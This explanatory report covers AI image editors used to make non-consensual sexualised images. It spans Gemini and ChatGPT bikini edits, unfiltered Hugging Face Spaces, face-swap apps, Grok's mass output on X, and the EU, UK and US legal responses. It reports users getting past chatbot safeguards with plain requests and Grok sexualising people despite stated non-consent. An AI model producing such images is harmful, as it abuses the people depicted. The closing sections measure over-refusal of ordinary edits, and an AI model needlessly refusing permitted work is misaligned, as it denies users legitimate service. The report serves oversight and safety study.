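The card gives no results for any of these, such as how often testers obtained a sexual image or how many requests the filters blocked. It also doesn't report whether anyone tested edits of uploaded photos of people. For more on safety, it refers readers to the card for the text model that Google built this one from. Google DeepMind describes its work on Nano Banana 2 in similar terms, mentioning data filtering and tests for child safety.

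The June card contains no figure comparable to OpenAI's failure rate for sexual prompts. Outsiders therefore have no figures to examine or dispute, though this doesn't mean Google's filters are worse.

### Bikini edits in Gemini and ChatGPT

In December 2025, WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. Many of the women had not consented. Mwende (2025) describes the findings in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, an article for the Kenyan newspaper The Star.

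WIRED found a Reddit thread where users traded methods for getting sexual images out of Gemini. One user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and another supplied it. After WIRED alerted Reddit, the company removed the request and the picture. It had also banned the forum where the thread appeared.

WIRED then ran a few tests of its own and turned photos of fully clothed women into bikini images using simple requests in plain English. The tests were too few to establish how often the services refused such edits. The results are still more worrying than a success by expert testers would be, because the edits required no special skill.

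Google replied that it had clear policies against using its tools to generate "sexually explicit content" and that it kept updating the tools to match. This doesn't quite address the complaint, because a picture of a woman in a bikini is usually not sexually explicit, so a filter could enforce that policy perfectly and still allow the edit. Google's separate ban on facilitating non-consensual intimate imagery fits the case better, but applying it requires some way to detect that the woman was wearing a sari in the original photo.

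OpenAI told WIRED that earlier that year it had loosened some of its limits on adult bodies in nonsexual situations. Its policy still forbade altering another person's likeness without consent, and it took action against people who made explicit deepfakes, including banning their accounts. The looser limits probably helped people who wanted to repair beach photos. They also made swimwear in the finished picture a weaker reason to block it, so blocking depends more on a check that compares the picture with the upload.

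There is little evidence of later changes. In its September 2026 system card, OpenAI listed a check that considers the photo and instruction together. In The Guardian's test the following month, ChatGPT and Gemini each refused at least one request to remove clothing or a head covering. But a request to remove a dress is more obvious than a request to swap it for a bikini, so these refusals don't show whether the December edits would still work.

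### Hugging Face's Spaces

Google and OpenAI each run their own models and write their own filters. On Hugging Face, different people can do those jobs. The company hosts models and "Spaces", which are free demos that anyone can use in a browser. One developer may release an open-weight model, a second may write a Space around it, and Hugging Face provides the website and the computers. The result is a hosted image editor. Someone could check each upload, but it's less obvious who should.

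*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), published by the research group AI Forensics, reports three tests of Hugging Face. In the first, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, on 25 June 2026, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the output, and none contained a check on the prompt or the uploaded image.

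About 15 of the nearly 500 Spaces in the sample make up that 3%. Most of that small group used the Stable Diffusion safety filter described earlier, which would do little to stop a bikini edit.

The method could have missed some checks, because a Space may send its requests to an outside company whose filter would not appear in the Space's code. The researchers acknowledge that the language model may also have misread some programs. But neither problem seems large enough to make the 3% figure reassuring.

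Missing checks would matter less if the models themselves refused such edits. The second test covered the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a short, plain request to undress her. Seven complied, and because the researchers did not disguise the request, the other two may still have been vulnerable to a more determined user.

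In the third test, the researchers measured what people ask for by setting up their own image-editing Spaces and logging the instructions visitors submitted, without recording who the visitors were. The Spaces produced no pictures and showed every visitor an error message. In a week, the researchers collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. They used an open-weight Google model to sort them and checked some of its decisions by hand.

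| Group | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the photo | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests that target a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Requests that concern a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

The numbers in the last column are estimates from the percentages. About 61% of submissions were attempts at a sexualised edit of the person shown, and 95% of the people in those submissions were women. Most other submissions were ordinary edits, such as removing a background or restoring a picture.

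Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they never advertised the Spaces as tools for sexual images. That's plausible for Spaces that do advertise themselves that way, but the figure could be too high for other editing Spaces. Visitors who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and removing duplicates wouldn't catch the reworded requests. The researchers also couldn't tell how many uploaded photos showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

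The figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Gemini. People whose requests are blocked there have more reason to try Hugging Face than people who only want to brighten a holiday photo. Some of the abusive requests logged in this test may be ones that another company's filter had already blocked.

With so many bad requests, filtering would cost ordinary users of these Spaces very little. The example classifier in the first section caught 90% of bad requests and wrongly flagged about 0.6% of permitted ones. If it made errors at the same rates here, and the other 426 requests were all permitted, it would flag about 590 requests rightly and 3 wrongly:

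precision = 590 / (590 + 3) ≈ 99.5%

The same error rates gave a precision of 60% in the first section, where only 1% of requests were bad. A Space's author can't easily argue that a filter would mostly annoy innocent people.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's content policy already forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The researchers showed the company their findings before publication and took some of its feedback into account.

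In a letter of 30 July 2026 published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), US Senator Margaret Wood Hassan cited a WIRED report that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of editing tools had adopted safeguards, and that it was working on the problem. The company had also reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked for answers by 20 August on whether it had ever tried, what exactly had prevented it and how many Spaces it had removed.

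One filter might not fit all 1.5 million Spaces on Hugging Face, because different people wrote them in different ways. But the company could reduce the abuse without reading every prompt, by finding the Spaces that will undress someone and requiring their developers to add a filter.

AI Forensics built a prototype to show that it is feasible to search for apps that can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. The prototype tested apps on Hugging Face Spaces and automatically found some that could, according to a 5 August update on the web page for the group's study, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026).

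Acting on such a list would be harder than making it. Seven of the nine leading models failed the earlier test, so a search like this would probably flag many general-purpose editors along with the dedicated undressing tools. If Hugging Face deleted them all, people would lose tools they use to restore old pictures. Requiring Spaces to have a filter to stay online would do less damage, but someone would have to retest each Space whenever its author changed the code or the model.

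### Face-swap apps

A face-swap app puts the face from one photo onto the body in another. Its developers may advertise it for jokes among friends, but it can also put a classmate's face on a nude body. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested whether the apps prevent this.

The researchers searched for "face swap" in Apple's and Google's app stores and collected 420 apps. To qualify, an app had to accept two still images of the user's choice, one for the face and one for the body. That ruled out 82 apps with no face-swap feature and 50 that offered only the developer's pictures as bodies. Another 43 had disappeared from the stores before testing began, and 38 didn't work. After some smaller exclusions, 155 apps remained.

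The researchers tested each app by hand with four pairs of images, one each for a light-skinned woman, a light-skinned man, a dark-skinned woman and a dark-skinned man. In each pair, one image showed a clothed person, who supplied the face, and the other showed a nude person, who supplied the body. All the people were AI-generated so that no real person appeared in a nude image. The researchers used each app as an ordinary customer would, paying where necessary, and didn't try to trick any filter.

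If an app gave only a vague error, the researchers repeated the swap with two clothed images. If the second swap worked, they concluded the app had blocked the nudity and counted the refusal as a success. If it also failed, they treated the app as broken and left it out.

| Result | Apple's App Store | Google Play | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made all four nude swaps | 68 (80.0%) | 41 (58.6%) | 109 (70.3%) |
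| Made some of them | 7 (8.2%) | 9 (12.9%) | 16 (10.3%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (11.8%) | 20 (28.6%) | 30 (19.4%) |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

Daffalla and colleagues conclude that 70% of the apps had no technical safeguard. Some displayed a warning against explicit material but made the picture anyway. One app blurred the genitals, but the researchers still counted the result as a nude swap because most of the body remained visible.

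These results are worse than they may look, because a nude swap is about the easiest kind of abuse to detect. The user uploads the nude body, so an old-fashioned nudity classifier could block the swap before it starts, without interpreting an instruction or comparing two pictures. The 30 apps that passed may not be safe in general, because an app that checks only for nudity would still put the classmate's face on a body in a bikini.

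Of the 16 apps that failed on some pairs, 8 failed only on people with dark skin and 3 only on people with light skin. The researchers link this to earlier findings of skin-tone bias in deepfake detection. The difference may reflect a real bias, but the numbers are small. If filters were equally likely to fail on either skin tone, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about 23% of the time. The test also used only one nude body for each combination of sex and skin tone, so pose or lighting could explain some of the difference. Reface, the most popular app in the sample with more than 100 million Android installs, failed only on the man with dark skin.

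Popular apps were no safer than less popular ones. None of the 155 apps mentioned undressing or nude images in its store description, so a store that removes only apps advertised for that purpose would have kept all of them.

The gap between the two stores is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). Daffalla and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that Google requires apps with generative AI to block restricted content, while Apple had no specific rule like this. Different developers may also favour different stores, so the study can't show that Google's rule caused the gap. Even on Google Play, 41 of 70 apps made every nude swap they were asked for, which suggests that Google doesn't reliably test whether apps obey its rule. A reviewer could test this with the same four pairs of images.

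## Grok in January 2026 and the legal duties that followed

WIRED's December 2025 report on Gemini and ChatGPT described individual bikini edits. Within weeks, xAI's chatbot Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of sexualised images of people on the social network X. X had offered photo editing to a huge audience without an effective rule against undressing people. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and the European Union wrote a standard for safeguards into law.

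### Photo editing inside a social network

People complained as early as May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photos on X. Late that year X added a button for editing images, and by the end of December large numbers of users were asking for bikini pictures of real people.

On most services, an abuser has to find a photo, upload it, save the result and post it somewhere else. On X, a user only had to reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to change her photo, and Grok's account would post the result. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), an AI Forensics study of 50,000 posts asking Grok for images, found that 95% of the mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts and that about 83% of the people asking appeared to be male.

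Other users could see an edit as soon as Grok posted it, so account review and later removal came too late. Only a check before posting could have protected the woman in the photo.

X seems to have had few people working on Grok's safety. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports of internal documents that put the safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, and compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. The staffing figure is second-hand, but such a small team would help explain why months of complaints had so little effect.

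### How many images Grok made

Published estimates differ because researchers counted different things over different days.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, in a sample of 20,000 images | 53% of the sample |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images of men, women and children | About 3.0 million |
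| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

AI Forensics collected its images without filtering for any kind of content, so the 53% is a reasonable guide to what Grok was making that week, but it doesn't measure the total number of images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the group's original report on the sample, found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Only 6% of the images showed public figures.

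The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, scaled up from a sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of 20,000 images as sexualised, and CCDH applied that share to an estimated 4.6 million images that Grok had made:

12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 65%

65% × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

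If the sample was random, sampling error would change the total by only about 30,000 either way. Classifier errors could change it far more. If one in ten flagged images was harmless and the classifier missed no harmful ones, the true total would be about 2.7 million.

CCDH's estimate for children is much less certain. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives it as 23,000 images "likely depicting minors", which corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000, and someone also had to judge age from appearance. Vergnolle's claim of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material is stronger than the estimate supports. AI Forensics found people who looked under 18 in 2% of its sample, but that share covers all kinds of image.

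For their New York Times analysis (2026), Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find images of women and the other to identify which were sexual. The newspaper's total of 1.8 million sexual images is larger than that sample, so it must also have scaled up its result. Its total is lower than CCDH's partly because it covers fewer days and counts only women.

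Oh's figure comes from a Bloomberg article, which The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reprints. The other top five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour over the same 24 hours. Some later accounts treat 6,700 as a peak. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, for example, has Grok producing "as many as" that number in an hour, and dates it to late December. But it is an average for one day in January, and the larger estimates imply higher averages:

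The New York Times: 1.8 million / (9 × 24) ≈ 8,300 an hour

CCDH: 3.0 million / (12 × 24) ≈ 10,400 an hour

Oh may have used a narrower definition or collected fewer of the images, or 5 January may have been a quieter day than most.

These totals include any sexualised picture that Grok posted, not just undressing edits. A woman who already wore a bikini in her original photo could be counted even if the user only added a hat. The totals also leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. The number of people Grok undressed is therefore unknown.

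### What X blocked

X first limited image editing to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could make sexualised images, and a payment record might make an abuser easier to trace. But the limit did not screen requests, so anyone willing to subscribe could still make such images.

On 14 January X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The block applied worldwide, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, but pictures generated from scratch were blocked only where they are illegal. AFP reported that X would "geoblock" images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing there, and that it was not immediately clear which places were affected.

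A country-level block depends on where the user is, so it does not protect a woman in a country that bans such images if the user is in one that allows them. The picture can still spread to her country afterwards.

| Where people used Grok | Restriction announced in January | What people could still get soon afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits by Grok's account on X | No real people in revealing clothing, worldwide | Leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
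| Pictures generated from scratch on X | Blocked only where illegal | Bikini pictures elsewhere |
| Grok's own app and website | Not covered by the worldwide block | Nudity and sexual acts |

AI Forensics found that the share of images on X showing people in minimal attire had already fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Much of that drop must have come before the announcement, so the limit to paying users or an unannounced change probably explains it.

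The New York Times retested Grok about a week after the announcement. Grok's account on X now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which showed a gap in a rule that names garments.

The app and website were a bigger gap. The newspaper reported that they still let people generate sexual content in private. AI Forensics found that images there could be far more explicit than those on X. On 19 January it was still finding pictures and videos from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, that seemed to show minors. The same company ran all these products, so it could have applied the same checks to each.

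The British regulator Ofcom gives a somewhat different account. It said in an October 2026 statement that, after talks with Ofcom in January, the company had blocked people from using the standalone service to make or view images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The company may have added this block after the journalists and researchers ran their tests, or the block may not have worked well. Ofcom doesn't give an exact date or publish test results.

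Reuters also found that Grok would make sexualised images of people even when the user said outright that those people had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* repeated this finding in October without dating the test, so the article does not prove that the problem persisted into the autumn. The most recent evidence is The Guardian's October test, in which Grok offered to replace an AI-generated woman's dress with underwear, which a service with a clear rule against such edits would not have done.

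### Which edits the EU ban covers

The EU's AI Act already prohibited some uses of AI. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Commission had not proposed this ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026. Parliament insisted on the ban because of Grok, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

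The final text published by the European Union puts different duties on providers, who place an AI system on the market, and deployers, who use one. A provider breaks the ban in either of these cases:

1. The system's purpose is to make such material.
2. The system isn't meant for this, but such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

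Dedicated undressing apps fall under the first case. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would fall under the second if their checks were too weak. A general-purpose editor may therefore keep the ability to draw naked bodies as long as its provider reliably prevents misuse.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A designer may therefore use a poorly protected editor for ordinary work, even if it produces such an image by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so someone at home who uses an editor to undress a colleague in a photo would more likely be liable under criminal or privacy law.

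The ban covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, list genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The table applies this to edits made without consent. The answers marked "probably" or "unclear" are interpretations, since courts have had little time to rule on the text.

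| Edit of a real person's photo | Does the EU ban cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Replace her coat with nothing | Yes |
| Replace her coat with an ordinary bikini | No, if it reveals no intimate parts |
| Replace her coat with a thong bikini, seen from behind | Probably, because the buttocks are exposed |
| Make her shirt transparent enough to show her breasts | Probably |
| Leave her clothes on and add something that looks like semen | Unclear, because it may not count as sexually explicit activity |
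| Remove only her hijab | No |
| Brighten an existing nude photo of her | No |
| Remove the underwear from a photo of her in underwear | Yes |

The second row matters most because requests for bikini edits set off the Grok scandal. The recitals expressly exclude from the ban realistic images of partly naked people that show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity. X's January rule mentions bikinis, so it is stricter than the EU ban on this point. A provider could comply with the ban and still let users put the colleague from the earlier examples in a bikini. She might have a claim under national privacy or image-rights law, which the amendment leaves in place.

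The last two rows depend on how the result differs from the upload. An edit of an intimate photo, such as a new background or more contrast, falls outside the ban if it neither exposes more of the body nor alters the sexual activity shown. Applying this exception requires comparing the result with the upload, and most services either lack such a comparison or have not documented one.

The ban protects only identifiable people, so it is narrower than a rule that applies regardless of identity. It might not cover a photo of a torso with the head out of frame, and it would not cover an invented person. But the simplest way to comply is still to protect everyone who appears to have been photographed.

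### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

The recitals give examples of safeguards:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- checks on prompts and results
- classifiers and filters
- restrictions on use
- ways to detect abuse and to report it

OpenAI's published layers cover most of this list. The law doesn't require every item, only safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system, which leaves some room for small providers and for developers who release open-weight models.

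To be adequate, the safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them, at least those that need no significant technical modification. A filter that blocks a request but allows a reworded version would probably not be enough.

The text sets no maximum failure rate, so it is unclear whether the 0.52% failure rate for sexual prompts in OpenAI's September test would pass. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, which sounds stricter than the recital's "sufficiently reduce". Recitals do not bind on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, although courts use them to interpret a law. A court may have to decide how much failure "reliably" allows.

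"Demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs test results to defend itself. It doesn't have to publish them, so Google does not breach the standard merely by not publishing its failure rates. But a company that never measured how often its editor undresses people would have little to show a regulator. Because the standard refers to the state of the art, a check that is adequate today may not be once competitors have better ones.

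Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that people report. If this duty had existed in 2025, users' complaints in May would have made it hard for xAI to call the December wave of the same abuse unforeseeable.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

### Consent under the EU ban

Consent makes an otherwise prohibited image lawful only if it is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, comes from the person shown, and covers the particular image or edit. A box ticked by the uploader would not meet this standard unless the uploader was also the person in the photo. Consent to pose for a nude photo does not cover an edit that exposes more.

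According to the recitals, a provider whose system is meant to make intimate images of people should have a reliable way to collect that consent and prove it later. Sora's verified characters show how part of this could work, although OpenAI never allowed sexual images in Sora. A general-purpose editor doesn't need such a process because it can block intimate images of people instead.

The ban doesn't cover virtual try-on tools that expose no intimate parts, or medical simulations made with the patient's explicit consent. Medical professionals may also use AI to depict a patient's intimate parts for diagnosis or treatment when the patient can't consent, such as in an emergency. Other users can't claim this exception by typing that a picture is for medical purposes.

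### Penalties and enforcement in the EU

Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Anyone can complain to the authorities or go to court.

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. This should cover ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. National authorities supervise most other systems, including many small undressing sites.

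For an AI system built into a very large platform such as X, the Commission is supposed to start from the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An assessment that omits the image editor is a poor starting point, though the AI Office can still investigate on its own.

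A day after the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to call the ban a failure. The Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent such apps from spreading. Judging by Daffalla and colleagues' study of face-swap apps, store descriptions won't be much help to these companies.

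Critics disagree about whether the EU needed a new ban. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing the DSA, which already required X to assess and reduce such risks. The digital rights group EDRi accepts that the harms are real but argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's regular procedure for reviewing prohibited practices.

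For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were shown in, or linked with, sexual deepfakes. Eight had manipulated images online at the time, and 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to an undressing app beside their biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues recommend extending the rules to such "gateway" pages and to the misuse of open-weight models, because most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU.

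The DSA alone would probably have been enough to act against X, if Vergnolle is right that X's risk assessment should cover Grok. It would be harder to apply to most small editing apps. The new ban applies to providers of any size on the EU market and gives more detail on what a working safeguard looks like.

### Duties in Britain and the United States

British and American rules deal mainly with publication. The US Take It Down Act covers the publication and removal of intimate images, including synthetic ones, but does not require an image service to refuse an edit. Both countries now require removal within 48 hours, as Shultz and colleagues point out, while the EU has no fixed deadline.

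A removal deadline helps victims whose pictures are already online, but it would have done little against Grok, which at the rate Oh measured would have posted more than 320,000 further images in 48 hours. If a standalone editor sends the picture only to the user, there may be nothing online to remove.

Britain's Online Safety Act goes further by requiring platforms where users share content to assess the risk of illegal content and to update that assessment before making a significant change to the service. Adding a photo editor seems like an obvious example. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk before it introduced or modified Grok. Platforms must also take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse, whether a person or an AI system made the picture.

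A chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Ofcom concluded in January that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. The same undressing edit could therefore be a matter for Ofcom if Grok posted it on X, but not if Grok delivered it privately in the app.

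City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* reports that British law makes it illegal to create and share explicit pictures of someone without consent, but that the rules are less clear when a platform's own software makes the picture. Mondaq reports that Ofcom has already fined an undressing site under the Online Safety Act, but for lacking robust age checks. In principle, a site could add those checks and continue to undress photos of adults.

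### Where the cases against X and xAI stand

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to cut off a site's payments or advertising or to block the site (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

By October, nine months after the images appeared, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. If Ofcom thinks it did, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. It had not yet issued a provisional view.

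The investigation has already had some effect. Ofcom found that accounts without verified ages could still see some pornography on X, and X has since fixed this. The company behind Grok, now called SpaceXAI, has also stopped people with British IP addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornographic images with standalone Grok. This is another location-based block, and Ofcom presents it as protecting children rather than the people in the photos.

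In January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission's DSA investigation was still open in early December 2026, and Vergnolle regards it as a test of whether the Commission will enforce the law while the US government presses it to hold back. The Commission had already fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, before most of these images existed. The AI Act's ban applies to what Grok makes now, but it is unlikely to help with the January images because it began to apply almost eleven months later.

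California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in January, AFP reported. In France, AI Forensics passed suspected images of minors to regulators. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Elon Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. She also cites lawsuits accusing xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out industry-standard guardrails.

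X says it removes illegal content, suspends the accounts responsible and cooperates with the authorities, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. These steps all happen after Grok has made the picture. Musk accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship". When AFP asked xAI for comment, it received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

Sarah Rogers of the US State Department objected more specifically, mocking the idea of banning X in Britain to protect women "from bikini images". EU lawmakers left ordinary bikini edits out of their ban, which gives her some support. But the sexualised images that CCDH and The New York Times counted included some of women covered in fluids or posed with sex toys. X itself decided to block bikini edits worldwide, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they were harmless.

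## Ordinary edits refused by mistake

The new laws give providers a reason to make their filters stricter, but stricter filters also refuse more ordinary requests, such as brightening a beach photo or retouching a portrait of someone in a sleeveless dress. Providers publish much less about these refusals than about the abusive images they block. OpenAI last published a rate of such refusals for its image tools in March 2025, and the most detailed independent test covers models that are no longer current.

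### What an extra layer cost in March 2025

In its March 2025 tests, OpenAI measured how often the system avoided making an image that broke policy, and also how often it avoided refusing a request that policy allowed. These are the two results for erotic content, from 364 examples by human testers:

| | Prompt and output blocking only | Chat-model refusals added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No violating image | 0.971 | 0.979 |
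| Permitted request not refused | 0.912 | 0.884 |

Per 1,000 cases, the chat model's refusals reduced violating images from 29 to 21 but raised wrong refusals from 88 to 116. If both rates are based on the same number of cases, about 3.5 more permitted requests were refused for each violating image prevented. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 364 examples were permitted requests, so the exact counts are unknown.

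In the automated tests of erotic content, where only 10 in 1,000 cases failed without the extra layer, adding it prevented 2 more violating images per 1,000 and refused 16 more permitted requests, or 8 for each image prevented. When the other checks already catch most of the bad requests, another layer can prevent few additional violations but can still refuse permitted requests by mistake.

Whether 3.5 wrong refusals for each image prevented is acceptable depends on what that image would have shown. Most people would probably accept it to stop an edit that undresses a real person. But the erotic test set covered sexual images in general, and some of the prevented images may not have shown real people.

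These figures are also old, and they come from people who were trying to defeat the safeguards. Even the permitted requests in such a set tend to be close to breaking the rules. When OpenAI tested text prompts meant to reflect real use, the system wrongly refused only 0.4% of permitted requests without the chat model's refusals and 0.7% with them, compared with 5.9% and 14.4% in the human testers' examples across all subjects. But the realistic prompts didn't include uploaded photos, and about 7% of cases still ended in an image that broke the rules, so the low refusal rate doesn't mean the checks were accurate.

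Later figures are scarce. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the checks on its video model Sora 2 wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless material in tests of sexual content that used a person's likeness, and 3.8% in tests that didn't. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't give a comparable figure. The "blocked" column in the Images 2.5 card counts every adversarial prompt that the checks stopped, and a system that refused every request would get a perfect score on the card's measure of unsafe images shown.

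### EditSafetyBench

The best independent figures come from EditSafetyBench, a test that Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. It has 660 images in 11 categories, such as violence, politics and sexual content, half of them safe and half unsafe. The images come from UnsafeBench, the collection that Qu and colleagues used to test nudity classifiers. Yang and colleagues paired each image with the same nine instructions:

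- three ordinary edits, which improve the quality, adjust the brightness or crop the picture
- three edits that reduce risk, for example by blurring private details
- three harmful edits, such as adding unsafe elements

The researchers ran all 5,940 pairs on a Gemini model, an OpenAI model (GPT in the table) and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor, and recorded whether each system returned a picture. The table shows how often each system blocked a benign edit.

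| Image and instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen API | Qwen run locally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe image, ordinary edit | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe image, risk-reducing edit | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe image, risk-reducing edit | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| All benign edits | 14.0% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Everyday photos, benign edits | 3.6% | 0.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

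The last row comes from 200 photos in a separate collection with no link to any risk category. Yang and colleagues compare it with the row above, but that row includes edits of unsafe images. A fairer comparison uses only the safe images, where Gemini blocked about 10.9% of benign edits and GPT about 7.0%. The drop from these rates to the last row is still large, so a harmless picture can cause refusals because its subject is close to something forbidden.

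About a fifth of the risk-reducing edits of unsafe images failed on both Gemini and GPT. A filter meant to reduce harm could, for example, stop someone from blurring a face or covering a body before showing a picture to a lawyer.

Whether the original image was safe or unsafe mattered most in the sexual category. In that category, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe images and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones, while GPT allowed 60.4% and 14.8%. In most other categories, the image made little difference.

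The 65.2% almost certainly covers all nine instructions, including the three harmful ones, so the remaining 35% or so is not a false-positive rate. Each group had 30 images and nine instructions, or 270 pairs, and 176 of 270 is 65.2%. The other published shares also match whole numbers out of 270. A perfect system would refuse the three harmful instructions, complete the other six and score 66.7%.

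As a rough estimate, Gemini wrongly blocked about 9% of the benign edits and GPT about 19%. This assumes that each model allowed harmful edits of these images as often as it did for safe images in general. For Gemini that rate was 13.1%, which would mean it allowed about 12 of the 90 harmful edits and 164 of the 180 benign ones.

For the unsafe sexual images, the pooled figures give only the minimum share of benign edits that each system blocked. Gemini allowed 66 of the 270 edits, so even if all 66 were benign, it blocked at least 63% of the benign edits. GPT blocked at least 78%. Whether these refusals were mistakes depends on the policy. Yang and colleagues count refusing to brighten an unsafe sexual image as an advantage, although they call this debatable. If a service judges only the requested change, a photographer should be able to brighten a nude study.

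### The same Qwen model with and without a service around it

Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor is based on a model that anyone can download, so the two can be compared. When Yang and colleagues ran the downloaded model on their own computers, it refused nothing, not even harmful instructions. The hosted version blocked 6.8% of requests. The difference probably comes from the service's filter, although the hosted model may not be identical to the public one.

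The hosted Qwen's filter seems to react mainly to the picture. It blocked about 12% of edits to unsafe images, whether the instruction was harmful or ordinary, and 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual images. A text filter, which Yang and colleagues suggest the service uses, would have blocked more of the harmful instructions. Much like older nudity checks, the hosted Qwen rarely refuses edits to ordinary photos, but it would allow almost any edit that undresses someone who is clothed in the original.

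The results for Gemini and GPT are precise but apply narrowly. The models tested were gemini-2.5-flash-image and gpt-image-1-mini, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones. None of the nine instructions was to undress anyone. The researchers chose the safe images that an OpenAI moderation tool rated least risky, which probably left out many of the swimwear and underwear photos where mistakes are most likely. They recorded whether a model returned an image but did not check what the image showed.

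### A million edits

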